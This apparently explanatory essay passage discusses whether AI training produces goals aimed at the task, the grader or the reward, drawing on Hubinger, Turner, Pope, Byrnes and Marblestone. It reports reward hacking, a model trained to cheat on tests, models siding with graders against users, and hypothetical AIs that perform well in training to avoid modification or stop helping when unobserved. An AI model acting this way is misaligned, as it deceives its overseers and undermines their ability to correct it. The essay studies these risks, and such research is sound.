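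A learned goal may also produce good behaviour only until the agent learns a new fact. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to collect dust and vacuums the floor because the dust is there. If it later notices a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil. Its goal fails in the same way as a forager's taste for sweetness does when the forager comes across a diet drink. Another robot aims to reduce the number of things in the world, and cleans because it wrongly believes that dirt ceases to exist when picked up. It would stop cleaning once it learned the truth, even though its goal had not changed.

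Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why training might produce proxies. A child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Training might similarly favour a model whose goals are easy to pursue directly, especially in a complicated environment. The comparison with evolution is weak evidence for this hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

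### Reward as a cause and as an aim

Turner (2022) goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target* and argues that training usually won't produce an agent that mainly wants reward. The argument starts from what a reward does in policy-gradient methods, which train an agent by directly changing how likely it is to take each action. DeepSeek's method of comparing answers to the same question is one of these methods.

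Suppose that a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of rubbish or leave it, and that it picks it up and gets a reward. In the simplest version, training changes the robot's tendency towards that action as follows:

change in tendency = learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the action)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 and a 0.5 probability of picking up rubbish, the tendency to pick it up rises by 0.05 and the tendency to leave it falls by 0.05. The probability of picking it up next time becomes 0.525. The reward affects only the size of the change. The robot doesn't need to perceive the reward or know that it exists.

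In Turner's example, a person gives these rewards by pressing a button. If the robot later found out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and leave it less interested in clearing rubbish. A robot that had learned to care about clearing rubbish would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone. Turner compares this robot to a person who knows that cocaine would be extremely rewarding but doesn't travel across the world to try it.

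Turner proposes testing which the agent would choose if it could have only the reward or only the completed task. Turner thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. But people also want things for their children that they will never experience themselves. So built-in reward may be only one of the things people aim at.

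*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward really is the aim of a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner accepts this for some methods. Value iteration, for example, keeps a value for every possible situation and passes each value back to the situations that lead to it. If cocaine on another continent has a huge value, that value eventually reaches the learner's present situation, and the learner sets off to get it. The guarantee depends on the algorithm taking account of every situation, and no person or robot could try them all. Turner's own argument covers only policy-gradient methods, so the disagreement is partly about which algorithms matter.

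Language models raise a harder problem for the argument. The robot learned to pursue rubbish before it had any concept of reward, but a language model's pretraining text already discusses rewards, graders and tests. When post-training begins, the model may already be able to reason that a certain answer would please a grader, and a high score would then strengthen that reasoning. Turner noted in 2022 that pretraining changes an agent's starting point in ways the essay didn't analyse. The essay also allows that varied training could favour thoughts about reward. Trying to please the grader might help with tasks as different as writing sonnets and solving mazes, whereas skill at sonnets wouldn't carry over to mazes.

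### Training as evolution or as growing up

Human goals differ greatly from fitness, so if training resembles evolution, one might expect a model's goals to differ from its loss. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a related use of this comparison, the prediction that AI will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did. Pope thinks training a model is more like one animal's learning than like the evolution of a species.

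Animals learn a great deal, but on Pope's account nearly all of that learning disappears when they die, and differences in reproduction change the next generation only slightly. In training, by contrast, each step starts from the parameters that the last one left. The feedback is also much more detailed than a count of grandchildren, since a single training step on a model with 1.3 billion parameters computes whether to raise or lower each one and by how much.

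This is a good reason to compare the loss with built-in reward rather than with fitness. But the contrast is less sharp for humans, because culture preserves some of what each generation learns, as it did for Arctic hunters and their kayaks. Part of AI development also works like selection. A company that trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best test results is choosing between finished designs without adjusting any parameters.

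But a score differs from a goal whichever comparison is right. Two sisters may have much the same built-in rewards and grow up in the same house, yet one may want above all to become a surgeon and the other to sail round the world. Their brains' rewards shaped both ambitions, but nobody could have predicted either from a list of those rewards. If the loss is like a built-in reward, a model's goals may be just as hard to predict from the loss.

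### Teachers inside the brain

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes distinguishes rewards from goals in his theory of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, produces useless output at first and learns during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited rules, and one of its main jobs is to send rewards and other training signals to the part that learns. The learning parts of a squirrel's brain and a human's are broadly similar, but they get rewards for different things, so the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the human learns to seek other people's respect.

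In this theory, wanting to get out of debt is a goal but not an innate drive, because the inherited part of the brain has no concept of debt. That part has its own simple senses. For example, a mouse has an inherited circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird, and makes the mouse run. Evolution could not have used the cortex's concept of a bird for this circuit, because of the difficulty Turner raised about genes and learned concepts.

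Byrnes has an answer to this difficulty, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains with the example of a spider in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). A person has an inherited tendency to flinch when something small and dark rushes towards their skin. Part of the learning system learns to predict the flinch from other brain activity. Cells that represent spiders help with this prediction, so their connections to the predictor become stronger. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" activate the same cells, and the person feels alarm without seeing anything. The genes therefore have to specify only a crude detector and a way to learn what predicts its response.

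Byrnes argues in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from inherited rewards of this kind. This view is consistent with the claim by Tooby and colleagues that learned values need a core set to start from. It also allows that a general learner could build most of what people consciously want, which is closer to the view of Tooby's opponents.

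In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) suggest that different areas of the brain reduce different losses, and that these losses change as a child grows. One of their examples, a computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, shows how a simple standard can produce an ability that the standard doesn't describe. The model learns to recognise hands, starting with a simple built-in detector for things that make other things move. These are often hands, so the detector supplies examples from which the model learns what hands look like. The model can then learn to follow a person's gaze, because people tend to look at what hands are doing.

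Marblestone and colleagues also suggest why evolution might keep the standards separate from the learning process. An improvement to a shared learning process would help every area, while a change to one area's loss would affect only that area. On this view, many definitions of error could share one way of learning, contrary to the last step of Cosmides and Tooby's argument. But Marblestone and colleagues argue that the brain needs specialised structures as well as many losses and a general network, for instance structures for memory and for routing information.

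In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Marblestone describes young songbirds that remember an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times. Some cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, respond when a note comes closer to the remembered song or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the brain suppresses these error signals. This is good evidence that a brain can calculate its own score from something it has learned, and can stop using that score when practice is over.

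The other evidence is less direct. Fruit flies have about 20 types of dopamine cell, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre. A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Many cell types could mean many types of training signal, but these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which may need specialised cells too. Marblestone calls the details of Byrnes's theory "far from validated".

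In the interview with Patel, Marblestone contrasts the many losses that evolution may have built with the simple ones that AI researchers prefer, such as predicting the next token. The contrast fits pretraining well but post-training less well, because developers now use different graders for mathematics, programming and medical advice. A larger difference is that a model's graders are outside it and usually stop when training ends, whereas an animal's hypothalamus keeps sending signals throughout its life. A released model has no built-in signal like the one that makes a person lose the taste for a food after a night of vomiting.

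### Siding with the grader

It is hard to test whether a model has learned to care about its task or its grader, because the two usually call for the same answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained models on invented documents that described graders' preferences as conflicting with those of users or developers. For example, a model might learn that graders like long answers when the user wants a short one. The researchers then measured how often the model did what each side preferred.

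Models increasingly acted in the grader's favour as reinforcement learning went on. The researchers also trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to cheat on its tasks. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's behaviour in the grader's favour by 86 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model.

Testing Turner's argument requires this kind of evidence, which counts against a strong version of it. If reward only strengthened what the model already did, and the model's behavior was not directed at the grader, a new belief about the grader should make little difference to that behavior. The upward trend also suggests that reinforcement learning can make the model's behavior more directed at the grader.

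But the result has other possible explanations. A model may treat a grader's preferences as evidence of what a good answer looks like, much as a student uses a mark scheme to learn what an essay should contain. This could explain some of the 33 per cent shift in the unmodified model. It is a weaker explanation for the much larger shift after the model was trained to cheat, unless that training also taught it to rely on such evidence. Alternatively, the model may have a different goal, such as appearing competent, and seek the grader's approval as a means to it.

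The 86 per cent figure also comes from a model that researchers deliberately taught to cheat, so it shows how far training can push a model but doesn't measure the effect of ordinary training. Cheating is also different from wanting reward, because a model that writes code to fool a set of tests may just have learned to make tests pass by any available method. It would fail Turner's test if it preferred to pass the tests and get no reward than to get the reward while the tests still failed.

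The experiment measured what the models did, not what they represent internally. A consistent preference for the grader's side could come from an explicit goal that the model uses, or from many small habits that together produce the same preference. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the model would be an optimiser only in the first case. Researchers would need to look inside the model as well as at its answers to tell which is true.

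### From a loss to a goal

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out three predictions about what advanced AI systems will want. The systems might want reward for its own sake, have a collection of habits that depend on the situation, or pursue almost any long-term goal. The same reasoning supports all three predictions, although they sound incompatible: a system with any of these motivations could behave in ways that training rewards. For example, an AI with a strange long-term goal might work hard in training because a high score keeps developers from changing it.

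The loss does rule out some goals. Suppose that a model might come to want to help users, to satisfy the grader or to write about cheese. It then does 1,000 varied tasks in which the grader always rewards the most helpful answer. A model that wrote only about cheese would score close to nothing, so a high score makes that goal very unlikely. But the other two goals would both lead to a perfect score. An observer who wants to compare them can use the following rule:

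odds after training = odds before training × (chance of this score if the model wants to help ÷ chance of this score if it wants to satisfy the grader)

Perfect answers are equally likely whether the model is trying to be helpful or to please the grader, so the ratio of the two chances is 1. If the observer first thought helpfulness was three times as likely as grader-pleasing, the odds are still three to one after 1,000 perfect answers, or a million.

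But if the grader makes mistakes, training favours pleasing the grader over being helpful, which isn't what the developers intended. Suppose the grader rewards a bad answer in 20 of 1,000 tasks. A model that always gives the most helpful answer scores 980, while a model that always gives the answer the grader rewards scores 1,000. Making the grader more accurate can remove this advantage, but even a perfect grader can't favour helpfulness over pleasing the grader, because both goals would lead to the same answers.

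*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results depending on what motivated it. After release, a model that wanted a high score might stop helping when nobody was checking, whereas one that wanted to help might continue. The same post adds that the original behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds to the list of possible motives, arguing that the assumptions that make it plausible that an AI will seek reward also make it plausible that it will seek other things closely connected with doing well in training.

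Biologists have the same problem with animals. A biologist who knows that a bird's ancestors raised chicks can infer that the bird probably has some tendency to feed its young, but not whether it feeds whatever is in its nest or only chicks that look like its own. Both rules would work until a cuckoo laid an egg in the nest. To find out which rule the bird follows, a biologist has to watch what it does with a strange chick. Højmark and colleagues did roughly the same with their models.

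### Where the comparison fails

Engineers write down the training loss, so a program can calculate it exactly for any text, whereas no biologist could calculate how a single conversation changed somebody's fitness. It is therefore easier to find out which goals would have scored well in training than which would have increased fitness.

A model can also have information about its score. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans couldn't have discovered DNA through their senses, so a desire to spread it would have required an inherited concept of DNA. A language model can read descriptions of its training methods, and may be able to infer from the wording of a task that a program will mark the answer. So the reasons humans didn't evolve a desire for fitness are weaker grounds for expecting that models won't have reward as a goal.

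Gradients, which specify how to change a model during training, can also reach every parameter, whereas evolution has to rely on simple cues such as living with a sibling. Post-training starts with a model that already has concepts such as honesty and harm, and it can change the parameters that use them, so a model could come to aim at honesty itself. But the training program doesn't identify which parameters represent honesty. It strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring answer, which may be honesty or skill at sounding honest.

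Finally, developers can change the scoring. If a grader rewards answers that recommend butter for burns, they can correct it and train the model again. Selection may need thousands of years to weaken a harmful taste for sugar, if it does so at all. But developers have to notice the problem first. In the mazes where every door is red, the agent that pursues red things gets a perfect score, so its developers would have no reason to change anything until somebody tested it in a maze with a blue door.
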